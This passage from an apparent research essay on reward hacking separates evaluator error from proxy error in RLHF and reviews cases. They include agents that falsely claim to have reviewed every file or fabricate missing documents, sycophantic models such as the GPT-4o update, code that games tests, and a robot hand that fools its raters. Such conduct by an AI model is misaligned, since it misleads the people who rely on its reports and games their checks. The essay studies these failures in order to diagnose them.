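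The model also has a counterpart to the independent hidden attribute. Suppose $y = a_1 + a_2$ but $p = a_1$. The best bonus rate is 1, and the worker does one unit of the measured task and none of the other. The surplus is 0.5, half of what an undistorted measure would achieve. The employer misses the gains from the unmeasured task, but the bonus doesn't draw effort away from it, because the cost of each task doesn't depend on how much of the other the worker does.

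Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, consider tasks that compete for a worker's attention. A bonus for one task takes effort from the others, so strong incentives become less desirable when the competing tasks are hard to measure. This is the economic version of the trade-off that makes $H$ fall as $A$ rises.

A larger bonus for the neglected task may not help either. The economics paper *Misaligned Agents* (2026) explains that if performance on that task is poorly measured, a bigger reward for it leads managers to game the measure more. Similarly, if evaluators cannot check whether answers are true, giving more weight to their truthfulness ratings would reward answers for looking truthful.

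Distortion resembles missing information, and risk resembles an inaccurate reward model, but the parallel fails in two ways, the first of which concerns noise. In Baker's model, workers choose how to act before the chance events happen, so noise does harm only if they dislike risk. Best-of-n selection happens after the reward model has made its errors, so it favors answers whose scores those errors raised. That is why noise reduced the gain from 2.51 to 1.77 in the example, although nobody in it was averse to risk. Manipulation, which economists also model, is a closer parallel, though *Performance Measure Properties* (2007) describes less empirical work on it than on risk or distortion.

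The other break concerns distortion, which can occur even when no one lacks information. An employer may see clearly what a worker contributed and still be unable to write a contract that a court could enforce. Gibbons describes firms that get around this with subjective judgments. At the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, about half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on a supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. When a measure leaves something out, the omission resembles proxy error if the employer can see what is missing and evaluator error if the employer can't, though Baker's angle θ could be the same in both cases.

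### The case for a single framework

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue for treating these failures together. Their Proxy Compression Hypothesis starts from the observation that human goals depend on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, while training uses a much simpler score. They describe the score as the output of a compression operator, which gives the same reward to outputs that differ in value, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument might receive the same score.

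One account attributes reward hacking to three interacting forces. Compressing the intended goal into a proxy creates blind spots. Optimization then pushes the system to exploit them, because this is often an easier way to score highly than improving real quality. The system and its evaluators also adapt to each other during training, which can entrench the blind spots they share instead of removing them.

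This hypothesis explains why ratings by people, ratings by AI models and automatic checks can all fail in similar ways. A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess with invented steps, even if it always judges the answer correctly. The hypothesis also covers changes during training, such as an evaluator's beliefs about silent logs becoming outdated. Dividing failures into evaluator error and proxy error at a single moment leaves out these changes.

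But compression alone doesn't predict harm. In the first version of the best-of-100 example, the evaluator compresses $V$ to $A$, and selection still raises $V$ by 2.51. Also, not all reward model errors are failures to distinguish outputs. A reward model that scores repeated rare tokens above a good answer distinguishes the two outputs but ranks them in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap as the true objective minus the proxy reward, which is the total error with its sign reversed. This is the right quantity for predicting what optimization will favor, but it doesn't distinguish between causes of the error. The proof and the fabricated argument could get the same score because the labelers couldn't follow the mathematics, in which case labelers with more expertise are needed. It could also happen if the labelers followed the mathematics but the reward model learned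 only to recognize the style of a proof, which calls for more comparisons from those labelers.

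## Tests that tell the two causes apart

### Why falling quality does not identify the cause

The usual sign of overoptimization, a training reward that rises while quality falls, doesn't show whether evaluator error or proxy error is growing, because optimization amplifies both. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula that holds for any bounded property $g$ of an output. If π maximizes the usual objective with training reward $r$ and penalty τ, then

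$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\, e^{r/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]}.$$

The average of $g$ rises exactly when $g$ is positively correlated with $e^{r/\tau}$ among the starting model's outputs. Suppose 10% of the starting model's answers contain an invented citation and score one point higher on the training reward than the other answers, which all score the same. Training raises their share to 23% at τ = 1 and to 94% at τ = 0.2. These figures are the same whether evaluators believed the citations or the reward model misjudged answers that evaluators would have rejected.

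Shapira and colleagues also show that a fault can become less common under weak optimization but more common under strong optimization, because strong optimization gives great weight to rare outputs with very high scores. Evaluator error alone can therefore make quality rise and then fall.

Two experiments come close to isolating the two errors. Gao and colleagues' gold model ruled out evaluator error, and quality still fell. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) included nearly the opposite case. A language model argued for an assigned answer to a question about a story, and a judge who couldn't read the story decided whether to accept it. GPT-4-Turbo, without the story, both picked the most persuasive of several candidate arguments and served as the judge, so proxy error was probably small. As the number of candidates grew,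 the judge's accuracy fell, because selection helped the models arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

A specification can fail without lowering overall quality. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained on visual rewards, reports that one kind of failure became more common even as task success rose. A developer who tracks only average success would miss this, so the tests below are worth running on particular faults as well as on overall quality.

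### Asking the same evaluators again

In the first test, the evaluators who supplied the training labels rate a mix of outputs from the optimized model and the starting model, without being told which model produced each one. If they dislike outputs that the reward model scored highly, the fault is proxy error. A Bradley–Terry reward model predicts how often evaluators will prefer one output to another, so developers can compare its predictions directly with the evaluators' new choices.

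In an early example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) optimized summarizers to varying degrees against one reward model and asked labelers to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

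A check on ordinary outputs would not have been enough, because a reward model can nearly match people on those and still fail on the outputs that optimization finds. In the same project, labelers made small edits to improve summaries. A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and human evaluators preferred it 84.1% of the time.

A variant of the test shows which features the reward model misjudges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon, vagueness or the use of lists. It collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority judgment with four reward models' preferences. The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness, but on only about 15%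 for lists. Proxy error is therefore a likely cause if training fills a model's answers with jargon. An increase in lists may well reflect what evaluators like, in which case asking them again would reveal no fault.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges were not the people who labeled the reward models' training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the labelers chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. Part of the disagreement over jargon may therefore be between the judges and the labelers, so developers should go back to the original evaluators where they can.

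### Asking evaluators who know more

If the original evaluators approve of the optimized outputs, the second test is to show the same outputs to informed evaluators, who might have the source documents, the system's logs or unlimited time. If the informed evaluators give lower ratings, the original ratings contain evaluator error. Access to information can make a large difference. In Khan and colleagues' study, a language model that saw only a question and two possible answers chose correctly 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 92.5% when it also had the full story.

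Informed evaluators will usually find faults in the starting model's outputs too, so the test must show that the gap grew during training. Win rates against the starting model can show this, because every rate would be 50% if training had changed nothing. Suppose the reward model predicts that evaluators will prefer the optimized model's answers 80% of the time, but the original evaluators prefer them 70% of the time and informed evaluators 45%. The training reward has gained 30 points over the 50% baseline. Proxy error accounts for 10 points (80 − 70) and evaluator error for 25 (70 − 45). Together these errors exceed the gain, so true quality has fallen by 5 points.

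That still doesn't show what caused the evaluator error. In the third test, the original evaluators receive the missing facts and rate the same outputs again. If their preference for the optimized answers drops from 70% to 50%, missing facts account for 20 of the 25 points. If it stays at 70%, either they already knew enough or the facts made no difference to them, and the cause is a bias or a standard that differs from the designers'.

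This third cause can look like missing information in the first two tests. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an evaluator might prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake either because the evaluator shares the mistake or because the evaluator knows better but still finds agreement more supportive. Giving the evaluator the facts can change the rating in the first case, but probably not in the second. More comparisons won't help in either case, because a reward model that fits biased choices exactly will have the same bias however much data it has, as Shapira and colleagues prove.

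How to give evaluators the missing facts depends on what they lacked. Those who had a document but no time to read it may need only more time, while others may need a pointer to the relevant line or an explanation from an expert. Experimenters can add these one at a time to see which changes the ratings. If they simply announce that an answer is wrong, they learn only whether evaluators defer to them. When the relevant fact is an outcome, experimenters have to wait until it is known, as in hindsight feedback.

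### Changing the training run

The fourth test requires developers to train two new models, one on more labels of the same kind and one on the original number of labels from evaluators who have the missing facts. If the extra labels improve true quality, proxy error was part of the problem, and if the added facts improve it, missing information was part of the problem. Extra labels won't remove a problem caused by missing information, as Lang and colleagues' analysis implies. In the best-of-100 example with a harmful trade-off, a better fit to the uninformed ratings made that problem worse.

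A lack of improvement from extra labels doesn't identify the cause if the labels cover the wrong outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces overoptimization to the growing difference between the model in training and the starting model, whose outputs the reward model learned from. Its analysis shows that standard RLHF may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data. New labels should therefore cover outputs from the optimized model, because otherwise proxy error can persist and be mistaken for evaluator error.

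Both runs must also apply the same optimization pressure. Using the same τ doesn't guarantee this, because doubling the spread of a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving τ. Developers can instead use the same training method and stop both runs at the same KL divergence, or apply best-of-$n$ with the same $n$.

The fifth test is a control that trains the model directly on the target reward, which is possible only where someone can compute that reward, for example from an answer key. If quality rises, the training algorithm works and the original reward was at fault. If quality doesn't rise, the problem may lie elsewhere, perhaps in the algorithm or in what the model was given to read. The control removes evaluator error and proxy error together, so it can't tell them apart.

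The table shows what each test should find if only one cause is at work.

| Test | Proxy error | Missing facts | Bias or a different standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same evaluators rate optimized outputs afresh | Ratings fall short of the reward model's prediction | Ratings match the prediction | Ratings match the prediction |
| 2. Informed evaluators rate the same outputs | They agree with the original evaluators | They give lower ratings | They give lower ratings, unless they share the bias |
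| 3. Original evaluators receive the facts | Little change | Ratings fall | Little change |
| 4a. More labels of the same kind, same pressure | Quality improves | No improvement, or a decline | No improvement, or a decline |
| 4b. Facts for the evaluators, same pressure | Little change | Quality improves | Little change |
| 5. Training on the target reward | Quality improves | Quality improves | Quality improves |

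### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen and colleagues' study, the source of the made-up statistics about open-access journals, suits these tests because it measured both human approval and correctness. In the first of its two tasks, a model read a passage from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about texts averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answers. In the second task, a model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, of which there were 34 on average.

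Wen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For question answering, they tried rewarding the models with a task-specific reward model fitted to judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected, and with a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

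They then hired 35 people from the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. The Upwork evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

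Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely improved. The false positive rate below is the share of incorrect outputs that evaluators judged correct, counting only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
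| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540 before), so reduced effort doesn't explain the change. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the trained model's outputs, so the change didn't come from a few gullible people.

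As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the original rewards. Evaluators often answered "unsure" when judging answers to the reading questions, because this reward did not train the models to argue convincingly.

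### What the results support

Approval and correctness are both yes-or-no judgments here, so we can subtract one from the other. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points and correctness hardly changed, so evaluator error grew by nearly as much as approval. The untimed readers and the benchmark's tests, which determined correctness, served as the informed evaluators.

Proxy error is harder to assess, because the evaluators didn't supply the training labels. It seems small for the programs. Passing the two easiest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with an evaluator's verdict, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators' verdicts. The reading task has no such comparison.

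Wen and colleagues didn't run the third test, so their data don't show why the evaluators were wrong. The evaluators had the passage but only three minutes, and may have lacked time to find the relevant lines. They may also have been too impressed by confident arguments, which more time might not have changed. The error rate of 58.5% suggests that the arguments caused some of the errors, because random guessing would be wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues' human judges did better after seeing only the question and the two answers. They were right 60% of the time, though they were different people answering different questions. The arguments could have misled a biased evaluator, or an unbiased one who wrongly assumed that anything in quotation marks came from the passage.

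For the programs, the cause is more clearly missing information. In one case, a program the model wrote after RLHF passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The evaluator had not seen the benchmark's results, and almost certainly no one who had would call the program correct. Wen and colleagues also found that the trained model's incorrect programs were more complex and had fewer helper functions, which made evaluators rely more on the tests they had time to write.

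An experiment close to the fourth test has been run on the reading task. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original experiment's code and found that the reward models never saw the passage and the model in training saw only its opening. By GPT-4o's estimate, that opening was too short to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. They repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

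Chandna and colleagues show that missing information mattered a great deal in the reading task, but the models lacked it, not the evaluators. Wen's evaluators had access to the passage and the reward model didn't, so this counts as proxy error, as with the hidden context in the Pell Grant example. Fixing it requires a longer input to the reward model, and giving evaluators more time wouldn't help. The shortened passage given to the model in training is a separate fault, because a model can't reliably answer a question about a text without the relevant part, whatever the reward.

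The labels for the task-specific reward model were also based on incomplete information. They came from Khan and colleagues' judges, who had no time limit but couldn't read the story. Those judges could see which quotations a program had verified, an aid the reward model also lacked.

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues limited the information deliberately because real evaluators also can't check everything. That is true of many evaluators, but the design weakens the study's claim to show what ordinary RLHF does, since developers would normally give a reward model the text that an answer is about. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so it is still unknown whether a model trained with the full passage would have misled evaluators. They also checked the programming task less closely. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short, and programs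 were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test whether these limits affected the results.

Researchers have cited the study for both explanations. Wen and colleagues call the misleading behavior in their study a consequence of Goodhart's law, while Lang and colleagues cite it as evidence of deceptive behavior that arises when evaluators have partial observations or limited time. These readings are compatible because Goodhart's law describes how the evaluators' judgments got worse under optimization, and partial observability is one account of why the evaluators could be exploited. The programming results fit both explanations. For the reading task, there is good evidence that evaluator error grew but weak evidence that lack of time caused it, and part of the failure came from models that had not seen the text.

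### When the tests give the wrong answer

Failed optimization can look like either cause. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original reading experiment, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time. A model that always picks the same letter will be right about half the time, however good its reward is, while its arguments can keep earning higher scores. The fifth test should catch many such faults. The test can also fail for an unrelated reason, because a model that almost never produces a correct output has very little to learn from when only correct outputs earn a reward.

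Disagreement among raters makes the first two tests harder to interpret. If different people supply the new ratings, those ratings will differ from the old labels even where the reward model fitted the labels perfectly, which looks like proxy error. Developers can estimate this effect by having two groups rate the same outputs and measuring how much their ratings differ. Disagreement can also look like evaluator error. If the win rate drops from 70% to 50% when informed evaluators take over, the facts may have removed the optimized model's advantage, or the informed evaluators may be choosing at random. Asking them the same questions twice helps distinguish these explanations, as it does with a split vote.

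Reference labels can also be wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, warns that training on reference answers can overfit an incomplete target, and that training on tests can exploit what the tests leave out. A program that passes 34 tests may fail a 35th, in which case the second diagnostic test would understate evaluator error and the control would reward some incorrect programs. But wrong labels probably don't explain the reading results. GPT-4o, given the full passages, agreed with the answer key on 92% to 95% of the questions, and the same key applied to the models before and after RLHF.

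An AI model can serve as the informed evaluator, but it may share the errors it is supposed to find. The same survey notes that errors can transfer between AI judges from different model families. If the AI judge agrees with the original evaluators, the outputs may be good, or the judge and the evaluators may have missed the same fault.

The hardest cases are those with no informed evaluator, such as a proof too difficult for any available expert to check. Developers can't run the second, third and fifth tests in these cases. They can still run the first test and collect more labels, but without a measure of true quality they can only see whether the original evaluators like the results better. This can reveal proxy error, but if the evaluators approve of an output, developers can't tell whether it is good or has faults that nobody can see.

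Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by using questions with known answers and withholding the text from the judges, which creates an artificial gap between the judges and the informed evaluator. They acknowledge that their models' only advantage was access to information, whereas future systems may also reason better than their human judges. It is uncertain how well a diagnosis made by withholding a text would carry over to a proof that is available to everyone but too difficult for anyone to follow.

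## Which reported failures fit which cause

Few of the papers reporting the best-known failures of reward training were written to separate evaluator error from proxy error. Most diagnoses therefore rest on evidence collected for another purpose, and some are much firmer than others.

### The boat that circled for points

The strongest case of a proxy failure involved no human ratings. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behavior, describes how a team in 2016 trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. The team wanted the agent to win races but rewarded it with the game's own score, which also counts targets hit along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, and it didn't finish the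 race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

The score was the training reward, and no evaluator was involved who could have lacked information. Someone rating the agent's play would have needed no extra facts, because anyone watching the screen can see that a burning boat going in circles isn't winning. Evaluator error would have been about zero, which leaves proxy error. But nobody had fitted this score to ratings, so collecting more comparisons would not have helped, and the repair is to change the score.

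The designers hadn't foreseen the lagoon, so they too lacked a fact, but knowing it would not have changed how anyone rated the races. They needed it to choose a score. Dharna and colleagues doubt the agent would have learned to circle on a course with a different layout, and conclude that one can't judge a reward without studying the environment.

Such a repair worked in another of their cases, where an agent playing *Pokémon Red* earned a reward for reaching screens it hadn't seen before. It stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new images. Its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, which required no further information about what the agent was doing, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

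### Longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated why RLHF tends to make answers longer. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences, aiming for more helpful answers in each case. The preferences came from human labels in WebGPT, upvotes on a technical forum in Stack, and deliberately better and worse replies written by a language model in RLCD.

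Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the gain in reward came from length by sorting answers into groups of similar length and comparing the models before and after training within each group. They also ran PPO with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a chosen length.

| Preferences | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
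|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the reward models. The judges were language models standing in for people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favor length themselves. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT, training on length alone produced shorter answers than choosing the longest of eight from the starting model (an average of 118 tokens versus 141), yet had a higher win rate (56% versus 48%). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive.

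The reward models provide the evidence for proxy error. The preference data leaned only slightly toward longer answers, but the correlation between reward and length ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data by length, the correlation disappeared and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little from those labels except length. Training with augmented data halved the correlation, to 0.35, and left accuracy slightly higher, at 62.5%. A reward model could therefore predict the labels just as well while relying less on length.

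Much of the added length also made little difference to the judges. Rescaling the reward during PPO on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judges still preferred the shorter answers 49% of the time.

A reward model that turns a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one fits the definition of proxy error, and this diagnosis is fairly firm. It would be firmer if the original labelers had rated the long answers, as the first diagnostic test requires. Some of the preference for length may be correct, and some may be the labelers' own bias.

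### The hand in front of the camera

The simulated robot hand from 2017 is the standard example of missing information. Evaluators compared two short video clips and chose the one in which the hand came closer to grasping an object, and the agent trained on a reward inferred from their choices. All the clips showed the scene from a single viewpoint. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp and was easier than performing one.

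This diagnosis is unusually well supported. The team kept collecting comparisons as the agent learned, so people were judging its current behavior as well as clips from an untrained agent. If the learned reward had drifted away from their judgments, the new comparisons should have corrected it. But the agent's trick fooled the people making the comparisons.

The repair also changed only what the evaluators could see. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team added visual cues that made depth easier to estimate, and this solved the problem. This is close to the test of giving the original evaluators the missing facts and retraining. The team's brief public account included neither measurements nor a comparison run with more labels from the original viewpoint. Even so, no other case here has a successful repair that targeted the evaluators' information so directly.

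### False reports of completed work

An assistant that reports work it hasn't done similarly exploits what users miss when they read only its final message, as in Shin's study of instructions about procedure. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, looked for such reports in ordinary file reviews.

Smyth and colleagues' benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. An agent must plan a software team's work from its backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review a computing infrastructure configuration, or decide whether a payments service is ready for release. They planted one to four defects in each set of files, and they asked the agent in the prompt to explain what its review had covered. All the files fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can process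 at once. The tools worked, and nothing in the instructions encouraged cheating.

Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did each task 20 times, except that Gemini refused three of the tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues used each run's log to determine which files the agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if a single line found only in that file had appeared in the agent's context. Another model then compared the agent's report with the list of covered files.

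In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, either because the agent claimed to have reviewed everything (52.8%) or because it didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The misleading share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

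More thorough work didn't make the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited delegation to subagents, additional copies of a model that each do part of the job. Agents that had to delegate more often opened every file, but when their reviews were incomplete, 83% to 100% of their reports didn't disclose it, depending on the model.

These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files with scattered evidence because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they developed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus. Rates also vary with the kind of task. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested agents under various kinds of pressure on everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase. They found no deceptive reports from Claude Opus 5 among the runs their judge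 could classify.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks that were impossible instead of tedious, because a tool was broken or missing, or a file was irrelevant or didn't exist. When the tool for reading a file was broken, the agents on average failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases. When asked to download and analyze a document that didn't exist, they wrote a fake one and presented it as the download in 45% of cases. The researchers did not count a fake if the file or the agent's reply hinted that it was synthetic.

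The instructions explain part of this. Many tasks demanded an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left little room to report a fault. Removing that demand lowered the rate of unreported failures by 23 to 40 percentage points in the three models tested. Telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered the rate of deceptive responses by 33 to 48 points, but between a quarter and a half of responses were still deceptive.

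Both benchmarks test finished models and don't vary how the models were trained, so they can't show which training signal produced the behavior. Guo and colleagues suggest that training puts more weight on looking helpful than on admitting gaps, but present this only as a plausible factor.

Smyth and colleagues offer two interpretations. In the first, evaluators couldn't check whether the work had been done and gave better ratings to reports that claimed it had. That would be missing information, as with Lang and colleagues' agent that hides its errors. In the second, the training tasks were easy, so the models always did the work they reported. The reward then never distinguished doing a task from claiming to have done it, and the models could have learned either goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. Evaluator error and proxy error could both have been zero on every output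 in training, so neither cause would apply. Correcting it would require harder training tasks, where the models' reports sometimes don't match their work.

Proxy error is also possible. Evaluators might have had the logs while the automated grader saw only the final message, as happened with the passages in Wen and colleagues' reading task. Zhang and colleagues report a case in which a grader favored the wrong run. Two agents had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. The other wrote its own text file under the label's name, sent it, reported success, and received the higher score for task completion. Training on that score would reward faking the label.

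The best evidence about actual training comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, which may have helped in similar situations. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the later GPT-5 never concealed that a document didn't exist, but it left a broken reading tool unreported in 62.5% of cases. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the still later GPT-5.6 models were misleading. Missing information is therefore the most likely cause of false reports, but this is a judgment about a plausible mechanism, and nobody has confirmed it by changing what the evaluators see and retraining.

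### Three routes to sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. The target is an honest and accurate answer, but the reward comes from people's preferences between answers. Sharma and others reported in 2023 that several commercial assistants were sycophantic, partly because of these preferences. After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

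There are three ways this preference could turn into a sycophantic assistant, and they call for different repairs:

- The rater doesn't know the right answer, or shares the user's mistake, and needs the facts.
- The rater knows the answer is wrong but likes agreement. The developers then need different raters, or instructions that tell raters what to value.
- The raters have only a slight preference for agreement, and the reward model exaggerates it. This is proxy error, and a better-fitted reward model should help.

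The 2023 result doesn't separate the first two routes, because the researchers controlled for whether an answer was true but not for whether the rater knew it. Shapira and colleagues suggest a way to separate them. If raters mostly reward their own mistakes, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person holds the belief in question, and using separate raters should weaken it. They haven't tested this conjecture.

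*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share either kind of bias, so checking whether they agree might not reveal it.

The third route is easy to confuse with the effect of optimization. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, a lead of 0.2 points, and half of the starting model's answers agree with the user. With an accurate reward model, training raises that share to 73% at τ = 0.2 and to 98% at τ = 0.05, where the penalty is much weaker. A slight preference among raters can therefore produce near-total agreement without any proxy error. If the reward model exaggerates the lead to 1 point, the share is already above 99% at τ = 0.2. Either fault can produce an assistant that almost always agrees, but a more accurate reward model would remove only the exaggeration.

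A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee that training will increase it, either. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak optimization, the result depends on the average log-odds with which agreeing answers beat correcting ones. For example, an agreeing answer might win 60% of its comparisons with each of nine ordinary corrections but only 1% of those with a tenth, excellent one. The average log-odds are then slightly negative, so the reward favors corrections on average even though raters usually preferred agreement in nine of the ten pairs.

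Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models. They took questions with known answers, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. For 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models scored the endorsing answers higher on average. Best-of-n selection made agreement with the mistake more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

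This is good evidence that reward models often favor sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether they reproduce their raters' preferences or exaggerate them. Finding out would require asking the raters about the same answers. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy reflects people's preferences and isn't a failure of reward modeling. However, their theory assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores, which largely excludes the third route. The most defensible diagnosis is that evaluator error contributes and that proxy error may add to it. It is unknown how much of the evaluator error comes from ignorance and how much from a liking for agreement.

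### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's published model guidelines discourage such behavior, so we can take those guidelines as the target.

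The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI has not published a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings.

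In its review before release, OpenAI came close to running two of the diagnostic tests. It gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The new reward was based on ratings from the same kind of people, so their approval suggests that the reward had captured what users liked. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spent more time with the model, thought its behavior felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it at that stage. OpenAI released the model because the users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

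That pattern points to evaluator error but leaves open whether users lacked information or enjoyed being flattered. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This suggests missing information, since users rate a reply before they see its effects. But missing information may not explain every case, because a user who asks for an honest opinion and gets praise may know that it is praise.

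The diagnosis also depends on whose judgment counts as the evaluator's, because the primary reward and the thumbs ratings came from different sources. The new training reward may have been accurate as a measure of users' ratings. But if the standard is the judgments behind the primary reward, adding the thumbs ratings introduced an error, and giving those ratings less weight would have fixed it without telling users anything. Sharma, McCain and colleagues later found a similar gap between users' ratings of Claude and a reward model's scores.

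### Code that passes the tests

Developers who reward a model for passing tests want code that follows the instructions, but the model can earn the reward with code that works only on the tests. Guo and colleagues describe a benchmark, ImpossibleBench, that changes programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. Any program that passes must therefore violate the instructions. Like the benchmarks on false reports, ImpossibleBench detects this behavior but does not show how the model acquired it.

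The cause depends on what a reviewer could tell from the code. If the program simply lists the expected outputs, any programmer who reads it will reject it. This is a proxy failure like the boat's, because the tests are a poor substitute for the programmer's judgment. The remedy is better tests. If the fault is hard to see, a programmer who reads the code and runs a few checks may approve it too, as evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study often did. The reviewer then also lacks information, and training on the reviewer's verdict instead of the tests would not solve the problem.

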